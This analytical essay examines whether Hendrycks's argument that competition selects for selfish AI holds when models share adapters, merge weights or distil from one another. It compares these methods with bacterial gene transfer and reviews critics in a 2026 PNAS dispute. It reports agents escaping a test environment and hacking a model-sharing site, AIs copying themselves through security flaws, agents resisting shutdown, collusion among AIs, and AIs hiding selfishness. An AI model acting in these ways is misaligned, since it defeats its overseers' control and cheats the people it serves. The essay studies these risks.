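# Do selection arguments for selfish AI survive weight sharing and model merging?

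## How AI models pass on what they have learned, and how bacteria share genes

Selection arguments for selfish AI apply the theory of natural selection to AI. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones out of old ones, and some spread much further than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks concludes from this that competition will favour selfish systems, which act to spread their own information, or that of similar systems, often at others' expense. Selfish behaviour in this sense needs no intent, as when a lion kills another male's cubs. The argument is about separate competitors that each pass their traits to their own successors. But AI models can also take traits from their rivals, much as bacteria take up one another's genes, and it is not obvious what the argument implies in that case.

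Suppose two companies sell AI agents that negotiate freight contracts, both built on the same freely available model. The first company's agent wins most of the business, partly because it bluffs. That company has also published a small file of extra weights that holds much of its agent's bargaining skill, and the second company loads the file into its own agent. A year later the second company has the market and the first has closed. The second company has won among companies, and its agent, now altered by the file, has won among complete agents. Among sets of weights, the winner is the file, which has outlasted the agent it came from and now runs in every copy of the rival agent. If the file also carried the tendency to bluff, then bluffing has spread even though the agent it came from lost.

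### Weights, and three ways to pass them on

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers in many layers. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights determine how the network behaves. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses as its main example, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes.

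Few developers train a large model from scratch. Most start with a base model, a trained model from which a family of later models descends, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a narrower set of examples, such as legal contracts or customer calls. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the base model, the fine-tuned model has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the change from fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned from the same base have weights θ₀ + Δ₁ and θ₀ + Δ₂, so they differ only in their Δs.

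Model merging combines the weights of several models into one model, with no further training. The simplest method averages the parents' values for each weight. If two parents started from the same weights θ₀ and training changed them by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the child's weights are θ₀ + ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂). The child gets half of each parent's change but not necessarily half of each parent's skill, because a network's behaviour does not vary in proportion to its weights. Halving a change may preserve a skill almost entirely or lose it.

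Averaging makes sense only if a given weight does the same job in both parents. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why this tends to hold for models from one base and to fail otherwise. The units inside a layer have no natural order. Reordering them, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a network with k inner layers of n units each has (n!)ᵏ equivalent arrangements. Two networks that start from different random weights end up in unrelated arrangements, and their average mixes units that do different jobs. Fine-tuning keeps the base's arrangement and moves the weights only a short way. The short distance limits how much damage averaging can do. Song and Zheng give a bound for two trained parents, in which the error of the average exceeds the parents' mean error by at most (c/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where c limits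 how sharply the error can curve as the weights change.

Plain averaging therefore needs weights of matching shape and, in practice, a common ancestor. The shape requirement has a partial exception. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) merged models of different sizes from Alibaba's open Qwen family, such as a 14-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one, by padding the smaller model or cutting down the larger. Their merges took only 1 to 5 per cent from one of the two parents, and mixes nearer to half and half often collapsed.

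The file in the freight example is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that gives a base model a skill or habit. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The developer freezes a table of weights W and trains an addition to it, so that the layer uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. A square table with 12,288 rows, a width that Hu and colleagues mention for GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, they hold about 98,000 between them. When Hu and colleagues adapted some of GPT-3's tables in this way, the file for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. To change the model's speciality, an operator subtracts one BA and adds another.

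Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares the base to a shared textbook and the adapter to one specialist's margin notes. The main limitation is that an adapter is of little use on a different base, just as margin notes are of little use in a different textbook. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, study adapters that a phone trains on its owner's habits, such as how the owner tags films. On the model Qwen3-1.7B, such an adapter has 17.4 million parameters, about 1 per cent of the base's total. The next generation, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 layers instead of 28, and three quarters of them are of a new type, so parts of the old adapter have nothing to attach to. There is still a problem if a vendor keeps the layers and only retrains their weights, because the adapter loads but receives inputs unlike those it learned from. An adapter can sometimes be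 converted to fit a new base. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes a method that lines up the main directions in two models' weights and projects the adapter from one onto the other, without new training data.

Distillation transfers no weights. Instead, a "student" model is trained to match a "teacher" model's responses to a set of prompts. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, thought that people too readily equate a model's knowledge with its particular parameter values. They preferred to treat knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of another shape can also learn. The teacher's probabilities are the most informative outputs to train on. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and the ratio between those two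 probabilities carries information about how the teacher generalises.

Distillation can, however, work from text alone. *SODA* (2026) describes the "black-box" case, in which a developer can see only the written answers of a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude. The standard procedure is to fine-tune the student model on those answers. Distillation is therefore the only method available to a competitor without access to the other model's weights. It also works when the two base models are incompatible. Chen and colleagues have the old personalised model label a batch of prompts, then train a new adapter on the new base to reproduce those labels.

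Developers can pass on an adapter intact, but mostly between models of the same family. Averaging also works within a family, but it passes on a diluted mixture of what the models learned. Distillation works across families, but it copies the teacher's behaviour only on the chosen prompts. The student's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises.

### What natural selection needs, and what it acts on

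In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so parents who contribute much to the next generation tend to have offspring who do the same. A population evolves as long as all three hold. Hendrycks calls these conditions variation, differential fitness and retention. His "retention" is a little looser than Lewontin's heritable fitness, because it requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, and it explicitly includes imitation.

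Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and thought that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. He also did not require scarcity, so two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. A population of AI models easily meets this standard, even if the models swap weights.

Swapping does affect how well traits persist. Averaging is a form of what biologists call blending inheritance. Gilestro recalls Fleeming Jenkin's objection to Darwin that if offspring are averages of their parents, a rare useful variant loses half its strength at every cross and disappears before selection can establish it. Likewise, if developers average a changed model successively with four models that lack the change, the change shrinks to one sixteenth of its size. The objection weakens if the variant keeps arising afresh. Genes avoid this dilution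 because each passes whole or not at all. An adapter that developers copy as a file also passes whole, but an averaged weight does not. A child model can also start from everything its parent learned in use, so the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which biologists rejected for animals, is routine for models.

Lewontin's conditions do not specify what the "individuals" are. They may be genes, organisms or whole populations, and the unit of selection is the one whose differences in spread explain which traits become common. In his example, some house mice carry a variant gene known as *t*. When a male has one copy of *t* and one normal copy, half of his working sperm should contain *t*, but Lewontin reports a figure of about 85 per cent. This is a transmission advantage, which means that the gene spreads more because it is passed on more readily, whatever it does for its host. *t* does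 not benefit its host, and males with two copies are sterile, so selection among mice pushes *t* down while selection among sperm pushes it up. Selection also acts on groups. One or two males dominate each small group of mice, and when those males happen to be sterile, the group dies out along with its copies of *t*. Selection among individual mice cannot by itself explain how common the gene is.

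Philosophers of biology distinguish two roles that "unit of selection" can refer to. A replicator is something that gets copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as something that meets the environment "as a cohesive whole", and whose success or failure there determines which replicators multiply. The *t* gene is a replicator and the mouse is an interactor. In the freight example, the adapter is a candidate replicator, and the whole agent, base and adapter together, is the interactor that wins or loses contracts.

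Lewontin observed that heritability is highest in units that are passed on without internal reshuffling, and that evolution runs faster where generations are shorter. For models that exchange parts, both points seem to suggest that selection will matter more at the level of the part than of the whole model. An adapter can move unchanged through several hosts, whereas a merged model may not closely resemble either parent. An adapter also takes far less compute to produce and replace than a base model.

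### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Selfishness concerns how one individual treats another, so the theory also needs a rule for when selection favours helping. The biologist William Hamilton's rule, as stated in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, is that selection favours a gene for a social behaviour if *rb* − *c* > 0. Here *c* is the fitness cost to the individual that performs the behaviour, *b* is the fitness benefit to the recipient, and *r* is the relatedness between the two. Fitness is often measured in offspring. If a helper has one fewer offspring and the recipient has three more, the weighted benefit between full siblings (*r* = ½) is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the gene spreads. Between half-siblings (*r* = ¼), the weighted benefit is only 0.75, so the gene declines.

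Relatedness here does not mean raw similarity. It measures how much likelier than chance the actor's partners are to carry the same heritable trait. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a common formula:

R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that actor and recipient carry the same version of the gene, and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. If partners match 60 per cent of the time and random pairs match 20 per cent of the time, R is 0.4/0.8, or ½. If random pairs also match 60 per cent of the time, R is zero. For the same reason, two AI agents built on the same base model have nearly all their weights in common, but those shared weights add nothing to relatedness if every other competitor uses that base too.

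Relatedness usually comes from family ties, but it can arise in other ways. *The inclusive fitness controversy* mentions "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which a gene gives its carriers a recognisable mark and makes them help others with the mark, family or not. The helper and recipient need only match at the gene behind the behaviour. *Horizontal Gene Transfer of the Secretome Drives the Evolution of Bacterial Cooperation* therefore defines relatedness "with respect to the locus controlling the behavior in question" (a locus is a position in the genome). By this definition, an organism can be related to the same neighbour to different degrees for different traits.

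*Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure of this general kind for language models. It subtracts the base model's weights from each model's weights and computes how similar the remaining changes are, for example by their correlation. Subtracting the base resembles subtracting Q̄. The result is a single figure for the whole model, but Hamilton's rule needs a figure for the trait. Two models can share the few weights behind a bargaining habit even if they differ in almost everything else that tuning changed.

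### Gene transfer between bacteria

Bacteria are the standard case of organisms whose relatedness varies from gene to gene. A bacterium reproduces by dividing, and both daughters inherit its chromosome, the large DNA molecule that holds most of its genes. Bacteria also acquire genes from cells that are not their parents, which is horizontal gene transfer. There are three main routes:

- In conjugation, a donor cell attaches to a neighbour and passes it a copy of a plasmid, a small DNA molecule separate from the chromosome.
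- In transformation, a cell takes up loose DNA from its surroundings, often the remains of dead cells.
- In transduction, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) packs up a piece of its host's DNA by mistake and injects it into the next cell.

Antibiotic resistance is the best-known result of gene sharing between bacteria. Suppose a gut bacterium has a plasmid carrying a gene for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. If it conjugates with an unprotected cell nearby before a course of penicillin kills that cell, the recipient gets a complete, working copy of the gene, and the donor keeps its own. The recipient may belong to another species. Its descendants inherit the resistance alongside a chromosome whose history is quite different from the plasmid's. *War and peace*, a 2014 review of social behaviour in infections, counts plasmids among the "molecular parasites" of bacteria because they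 can spread by infection as well as through their hosts' reproduction.

An adapter is the nearest thing to a plasmid in AI models. Both are small and separate from the main store of inherited information, both can add a working trait in one step, and both fit only certain hosts. But many plasmids carry genes that bring about their own transfer, while an ordinary adapter spreads only when a person, or a program acting for one, copies it. Merging and distillation, the other two routes between models, have weaker counterparts in bacteria. A bacterium gains a gene or exchanges one version for another, but it never ends up with the average of two, and distillation is closer to imitation than to any movement of DNA.

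Many bacterial genes also help neighbouring cells. Dewar, Belcher and colleagues (2024), in *Genes for cooperation are not more likely to be carried by plasmids*, give the example of siderophores, molecules that cells release to scavenge iron. Any nearby cell can benefit from this "public good", including a cheat that produces none. Whether a gene for making siderophores can spread depends on the relatedness of neighbouring cells at that gene, which depends on whether the gene sits on the chromosome or on a plasmid.

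*Is cooperation favored by horizontal gene transfer?* (Scott, West and colleagues, 2023) models a life cycle that makes the difference easy to calculate. Each patch of habitat starts with N unrelated founder cells, which divide until the patch is crowded. Every cell then meets a partner, and if the partner has a plasmid that the cell lacks, the cell acquires a copy with probability β. Finally, the carriers of the gene produce the public good, and the whole patch shares the benefit. In the example used here, N = 4, β = 0.6, and the gene is so rare that at most one founder in a patch has it.

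If the gene is on the chromosome, a quarter of the patch carries it after growth, and relatedness at that gene is ¼. If it is on a plasmid, it starts in the same quarter but also spreads to other cells. Three quarters of the cells lack the plasmid, one in four of these meets a carrier, and 60 per cent of such meetings transfer it. That adds ¾ × ¼ × 0.6, or about 0.11, so relatedness at the plasmid gene is about 0.36, even though the cells and their chromosomes are the same in both cases. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, as before, only the plasmid gene passes Hamilton's test, because its relatedness times the benefit is 1.09, compared with 0.75 for the chromosomal gene.

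The extra 0.11 in relatedness depends on a supply of cells without the plasmid. A cell that already has a plasmid of the same type cannot stably keep a second, so the extra relatedness shrinks as the plasmid becomes common. Once every cell has one, relatedness at the plasmid falls back to the chromosome's ¼. Biologists disagree about how much of the cooperation among real bacteria this effect explains.

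### Selfish toward other AIs, and selfish toward humans

Like the two bacteria, the two freight agents could be closely related at the adapter but unrelated across most of what tuning changed. If so, and if the adapter is rare elsewhere in the market, Hamilton's rule allows selection to favour some restraint between them. This is relevant to whether exchange makes AI systems less selfish toward one another.

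Even if sharing weights makes AI agents less selfish toward each other, it may not make them less selfish toward humans. People have no weights to match, so relatedness cannot lead selection to favour an AI's sacrifice for a human. The two agents might even show restraint by no longer undercutting each other, and then the companies that ship goods would pay more. Hendrycks's definition covers this case, since he counts nepotism, the favouring of one's own kind, as selfish. Selection would favour AI systems that treat people well only for other reasons, for example because customers drop agents that cheat them or developers decline to copy such agents.

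## The argument that competition selects for selfish AI, and its critics

If relatedness cannot protect humans from AI systems, protection has to come mainly from people, who can refuse to buy, deploy or copy systems that harm them. Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to wear down that protection. His critics expect it to hold as long as humans decide which systems to copy. Both sides mention that AI models can borrow from one another, but they draw different conclusions from this.

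### From variation to selfishness

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* claims that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Hendrycks goes through Lewontin's three conditions to show that selection will operate at all.

He expects variation because AI agents are likely to multiply gradually and because buyers want different things. An army wants defence, a company wants profit, and an individual wants an assistant tuned to their needs. Groups of varied models also tend to be more accurate than any single model, so developers have a reason to keep several.

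A model that takes half its traits from rivals resembles its own predecessor less, but it still meets Hendrycks's retention condition. Exchange changes whose traits the next generation retains, and Hendrycks requires very little for retention. Imitation is enough, and even a model that developers train from scratch qualifies if they reuse an older model's dataset. He also treats copying between rivals as part of the process. In his account of web browsers, Chrome did so well that Microsoft built its own new browser on the same underlying technology. He expects companies with weaker AI designs to copy stronger ones, as the freight company does when it loads its rival's adapter.

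Merging is more likely to undermine the variation that selection requires. If every developer kept averaging its model with everyone else's, the models would grow alike, leaving selection little variation to act on. Hendrycks cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, which says that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation in a population, so by his own argument heavy averaging should slow evolution. Swapping adapters need not reduce variation, since 20 adapters can be combined three at a time to make 1,140 different agents.

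The remaining condition, differential fitness, is easy to meet, since some AIs will attract more users and imitators than others. Being useful helps an AI spread, but so does appearing useful or being hard to switch off. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI so entangled in daily operations that turning it off would be a nuisance. Operators are less likely to deactivate it than an AI that is easy to turn off, so it persists.

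None of this yet shows that the winners will be selfish. Hendrycks argues for that step partly with examples from nature and partly with an argument about constraints. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less careful competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and detection is unlikely. Over many decisions it should earn more, and other companies will copy it. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that enough offences will go undetected. If customers, courts or regulators catch enough of them, breaking the law loses more money than it makes, and the law-abiding agent wins.

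Hendrycks responds to the objection that humans can choose to build honest AIs by arguing that competition largely determines their choices. A developer who selects against a profitable but harmful trait gets a less competitive product, and another company sells one that has the trait. Once a business depends on an agent, replacing it is expensive. He also cites IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 and followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Later deep-learning systems play better and do far more, but their makers cannot fully explain their decisions. Hendrycks thinks developers accepted this loss of transparency because they were competing on performance. In an appendix, he suggests that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, because people select for competitiveness.

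Hendrycks says that once the basic conditions for selection hold, the open question is how intense it will be, and that this depends on how fast AIs adapt, how many different ones there are and how hard their makers compete. Weight sharing and merging can push these factors in opposite directions, since averaging models reduces the number of different AIs, while copying a finished skill from another model is much faster than training a new one.

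### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effect on the spread of information, and his examples are broad. He counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of humans. He also counts an AI that pleads with users not to turn it off, since some of them will then protect it, and one that helps developers build more capable AIs that happen to be harder to interpret.

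This definition is so broad that part of the conclusion is almost automatically true, because selection favours whatever spreads. If spreading one's own information were enough to be selfish, every successful product would be selfish, including a spell-checker that people install because it works. The worrying claim is the narrower one that the winners will spread at human expense. It doesn't follow from the definition and depends on the arguments about detection and competition.

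In the same appendix, Hendrycks writes that, for simplicity, he often uses "selfish" for AIs that are altruistic toward other AIs but not toward humans. He compares them to a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder. The bee is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because its siblings and the queen carry the same information. A population of AIs could therefore have no internal conflict and still be selfish in this sense.

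Hamilton's rule shows how far selfishness toward AIs and selfishness toward humans can come apart when freight agents stop undercutting each other. One agent's restraint costs it *c*, benefits its rival by *b*, and costs their customers *H*. If we weight each effect by relatedness, selection favours the restraint when

*r*(rival) × *b* − *r*(customers) × *H* − *c* > 0

The customers' relatedness is zero, so *H* drops out. If *c* is 1, *b* is 3 and relatedness at a shared adapter is 0.4, the total is 0.2 and restraint spreads, whether the customers lose 1 or 100. Their loss affects this result only if they react, for instance by taking their business elsewhere, which would change *b* and *c*. So less conflict among AIs could leave humans no better off, or even worse off.

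Hendrycks notes that a selfish agent may do better competing with an agent that carries dissimilar information than colluding with it. Agents that exchange weights become less dissimilar, so by the same reasoning collusion should become more likely. He would welcome part of this, since he thinks endless conflict among AIs would be bad for the AIs too. But one of his proposed safeguards is a coalition of AIs, which he calls a Leviathan, meant to stop any single AI from seizing power. This safeguard is weaker if the coalition's members carry the same adapter as the AI they are supposed to restrain.

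Hendrycks's own treatment of kin selection contains a slip. He writes that kin selection happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness". It should be smaller. Dividing Hamilton's rule by *b* gives

*c*/*b* < *r*

The inequality as printed would reverse the earlier results for full siblings and half-siblings. It would also favour any costly sacrifice for a complete stranger, because any positive ratio exceeds a relatedness of zero, and then kin selection would make AIs generous to humans. Hendrycks concludes the opposite, which is what the correct rule implies, so the slip does no damage to his argument. (People also write the rule as *b*/*c* > 1/*r*, which may be where the confusion came from.)

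A more substantial problem is Hendrycks's inference that kin selection will make AIs nepotistic toward one another as a class. He argues from overall likeness, since humans are closer kin to cows than to AIs, and AIs are far closer to one another than to us. But relatedness in Hamilton's sense depends on whether the AI being helped is more likely than chance to carry the same variant, not on overall likeness. Suppose a new variant makes an AI help any other AI, to its own detriment. The AIs it helps carry the variant no more often than chance, so helping them puts the variant at a disadvantage, with no gain over its competitors. Kin selection can favour AIs that help carriers of the same adapter, but it doesn't favour all AIs siding together against humans, which would have to arise in some other way.

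Hendrycks considers several other routes to cooperation. The most relevant is reciprocity, in which two parties each gain by returning favours, because it needs no shared information. He thinks reciprocity would protect humans only while they have something to offer, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. He similarly argues that a team of AIs and humans will lose to a team of AIs alone unless the humans add something. Both arguments concern a future in which AIs are far more capable than people and no longer depend on them. Humans have a good deal to offer while they still own the computers and decide what runs on them.

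### Copies that share values

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), by Carl Shulman, examines an extreme case of cooperation among AIs. It concerns emulations, which are programs that reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. Software is easy to copy, so a firm could train one excellent engineer and run a thousand copies, all starting with the same values. If those values put a shared aim above the survival of any one copy, a copy may accept deletion when its task is done. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves in this way, and he calls such groups superorganisms. He thought that their size and coordination could make them more likely to override human values, though the coordination might also help to solve global problems.

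In Hendrycks's terms, a superorganism would be selfish no matter how devoted its members were to one another. The copies in Shulman's case cooperate because they aim for the same outcome. Two AI agents can share every weight and still aim for different outcomes, if one is instructed to get the best price for a carrier and the other for a shipper. Agents that share only an adapter for bargaining technique have even less in common. Exchange moves AIs toward a superorganism only if what they exchange includes aims that do not depend on whom each agent works for.

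### The reply from domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that the conditions are minimal, and that Hendrycks gets his alarming conclusion from a much narrower kind of selection. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals replicate, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in traits, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations range from paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones, such as most computer viruses, which replicate at different rates but have no source of mutation.

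Boudry and Friederich discuss exchange between lineages as one of their dimensions. In the paradigm case of natural selection, traits pass only from parent to offspring, so lines of descent form a branching tree. But AI developers borrow from competitors and from older models that are not direct ancestors, especially where companies publish their models. Boudry and Friederich write that "the algorithm of natural selection loses traction" as the lineages tangle.

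Boudry and Friederich give little argument for their claim that selection weakens when lineages mix, and bacteria are an awkward case for it. They note that gene transfer is common in bacteria, whose resistance genes spread between species under intense selection. Mixing weakens selection on whole lineages, but a gene or an adapter that moves intact between hosts can still outcompete its alternatives. Averaging model weights fits their claim better, because it blurs the traits themselves. They don't ask whether exchange would make AIs more or less selfish toward each other, and use it only to argue that AI evolution is less Darwinian than Hendrycks supposes.

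Boudry and Friederich put much more weight on who does the selecting. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since developers decide what to build, release and withdraw, and one version of GPT does not produce the next by competing in the wild. Domestication meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has often produced the opposite of selfishness. People bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the difference between natural and artificial selection, which Hendrycks sets aside as unimportant to the theory, is vital for predicting what kind of AI will result.

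Boudry and Friederich also object to the broad definition of selfishness. On that definition, one could say that cocker spaniel genes manipulate humans into copying them by producing floppy ears. They consider this misleading, though not strictly wrong, because it adds nothing to the explanation that breeders like floppy ears. A gene can be "selfish" in this sense whether or not the dog bites.

But Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and a military could select AIs for lethality while controlling every copy. The freight agent is a milder case. Its owner controls its copying and selects for contracts won, so if bluffing wins contracts, the owner will get an agent that bluffs. That agent is domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's standard and selfish by Hendrycks's. Both descriptions are correct, and the shippers are worse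 off under either. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose preferences determine the selection, and whether the people who bear the harm have any say.

Boudry and Friederich use historical cases to argue that competition need not erode safety. Competition made flying safer, because passengers care about safety and airlines that fail at it suffer. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that rival suppliers would cut corners. These cases show that competition can be compatible with safety. But a plane crash is public and hurts the airline's own customers, while a shipper who loses money to a bluffing AI agent may never find out. Boudry and Friederich mention two further differences themselves. AI has so many uses that regulators cannot list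 all the ways it may fail, and its makers don't fully understand it. On the second point, they reply that breeders worked for millennia without understanding heredity, though they add that potato varieties bred this way have sometimes turned out poisonous.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how humans select it and hides its selfishness until it is safe to act. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selfishness arose. In a properly Darwinian account, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without provoking developers to select against it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that. This is a fair objection to a purely evolutionary explanation. It is less useful to people who have to deal with the AI because, as Boudry and Friederich concede, a catastrophe would still be a catastrophe even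 if natural selection didn't cause it. Once an agent is selfish, for whatever reason, exchanging weights could also spread the trait, since a developer who wants an adapter for its bargaining skill may not know that it carries selfishness too.

Moreover, humans who control copying control only part of evolution. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a process in which AI programs write their own successors and humans decide which successors to run. Humans therefore set each program's fitness, but not the probability that it will propose a given successor, so they can reject every bad successor without ensuring that a good one is proposed.

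Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while humans control how AIs are copied. They agree with Hendrycks that selfish and dominant systems are to be expected if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Even then, they think highly intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but AIs planning for themselves would not obviously plan for human benefit.

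### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

The argument appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, in *Evolvable AI* by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, AI researcher Luc Steels and evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. They warn that AI systems may soon emerge whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by Darwinian selection. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such criteria or control. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

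One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Short computer programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody scored them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts how parasites soon evolved that left out the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts evolved resistance, parasites of the parasites followed, and cheats invaded groups of cooperators. Access to a neighbour's code gave programs in Tierra a new way to be selfish, but the parasites used that code without inheriting it, so they became no more closely related to their hosts.

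According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues also count adapters, merges and inherited weights among the reasons AI could evolve faster than living things, and compare them to horizontal gene transfer in bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a bacterium that acquires a resistance gene from another lineage does not have to wait for the right mutation. It adds that a language model might do even better, by predicting what function it needs to survive and then finding code that provides it.

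Boudry and Friederich think that exchange weakens natural selection, whereas Müller and colleagues think it speeds up evolution. The comparison with bacteria supports Müller and colleagues for parts that are passed on intact. But if buyers reward honesty, exchange will spread an honest adapter as quickly as it would spread a deceptive one in a market that rewards deceit. The comparison with gene transfer therefore gives no reason to think that sharing adapters will make AIs more or less selfish.

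Müller and colleagues rely on a different argument for the claim that evolution will go in a bad direction. Farmers bred animals for milk or meat, which did not help the animals escape, but developers breed AIs for cognitive ability, which might help the AIs do so. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control makes matters worse because it selects most strongly for whatever gets around it, as antibiotics select for resistance. Organisms can also do harm without being clever. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

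Boudry answered these points at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he then condensed into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, Not Feral*. He replies that ability does not create a desire to escape. Developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is true of chess programs, which can only play chess, but it is weaker evidence about agents that write code and operate computers, because their skills include those needed to escape.

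Boudry also examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues cite as a step toward an ecosystem. In this system, coding agents rewrite themselves, and the better versions become parents of further versions. He points out that the agents reproduce according to their scores on two sets of programming tasks that humans chose. He is right that this is breeding, even though the agents generate the variants.

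The two sides disagree more sharply about openly published models. Müller and colleagues argue that domestication requires central control, whereas anyone can copy and alter an open model. A company may select for docility, but downstream platforms may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that domestication doesn't require central control, since thousands of farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and breeds with no common plan. He adds that having a variety of selectors makes AIs less likely to all converge on one type, selfish or otherwise.

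Exchanging weights weakens that last point. Dog breeds stayed different because breeders kept them apart. Developers who use the same base model can all load the same popular adapter within a day, and their agents then converge on the behavior it produces, even though each developer chose freely. Whether this is bad depends on the adapter. Boudry accepts that human selectors with bad motives can produce harmful AIs, and compares them to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, but he objects to blaming blind evolution for the harm.

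In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) focus on the limits of testing. They argue that developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so testing may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Deception would give AIs leverage over people, which could help them gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible. They say the stakes are high enough that regulators should act before the evidence is complete.

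Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that developers may be selecting on behaviour they cannot explain, but repeats that breeders have always done the same. He distrusts the appeal to precaution, which he blames for needless deaths when governments held back nuclear power and vaccines. His main disagreement is about deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives in the biological sense because the genes for the pattern spread when the deception works. He argues that a language model has no such stake in a deceptive answer, because its future copying does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive.

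This is a useful test, but it does not reassure as much as Boudry intends. In his own example, the stake that matters to the theory belongs to the moth's genes, not the moth. If selection in AI acts on parameters, then a set of parameters can pass the same test. The freight adapter spreads because its bluffs win contracts and other companies copy successful adapters. This can happen without the agent wanting anything or the adapter staying in one lineage. Boudry is right that a deceptive answer in a single conversation seldom affects what developers copy, but deception does affect it when developers choose adapters by results and deception improves those results.

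Boudry also writes that current AIs have no drives of their own and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything. Readers objected in his essay's comments, and one cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a task in ways their operators did not intend. To form an ecosystem in Müller and colleagues' sense, agents would also have to keep making varied copies of themselves that survive human attempts to remove them.

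By this stage the two sides agree on a good deal. Müller and colleagues accept that breeding is less likely than an ecosystem to end in catastrophe, and that the self-copying seen so far did not evolve. Boudry accepts that AIs will plausibly go feral, through accident or malice, and that they would then be very hard to eradicate. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs hunting the feral ones, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides still disagree about how close the danger is, and about whether breeding for intelligence undermines the breeder's control.

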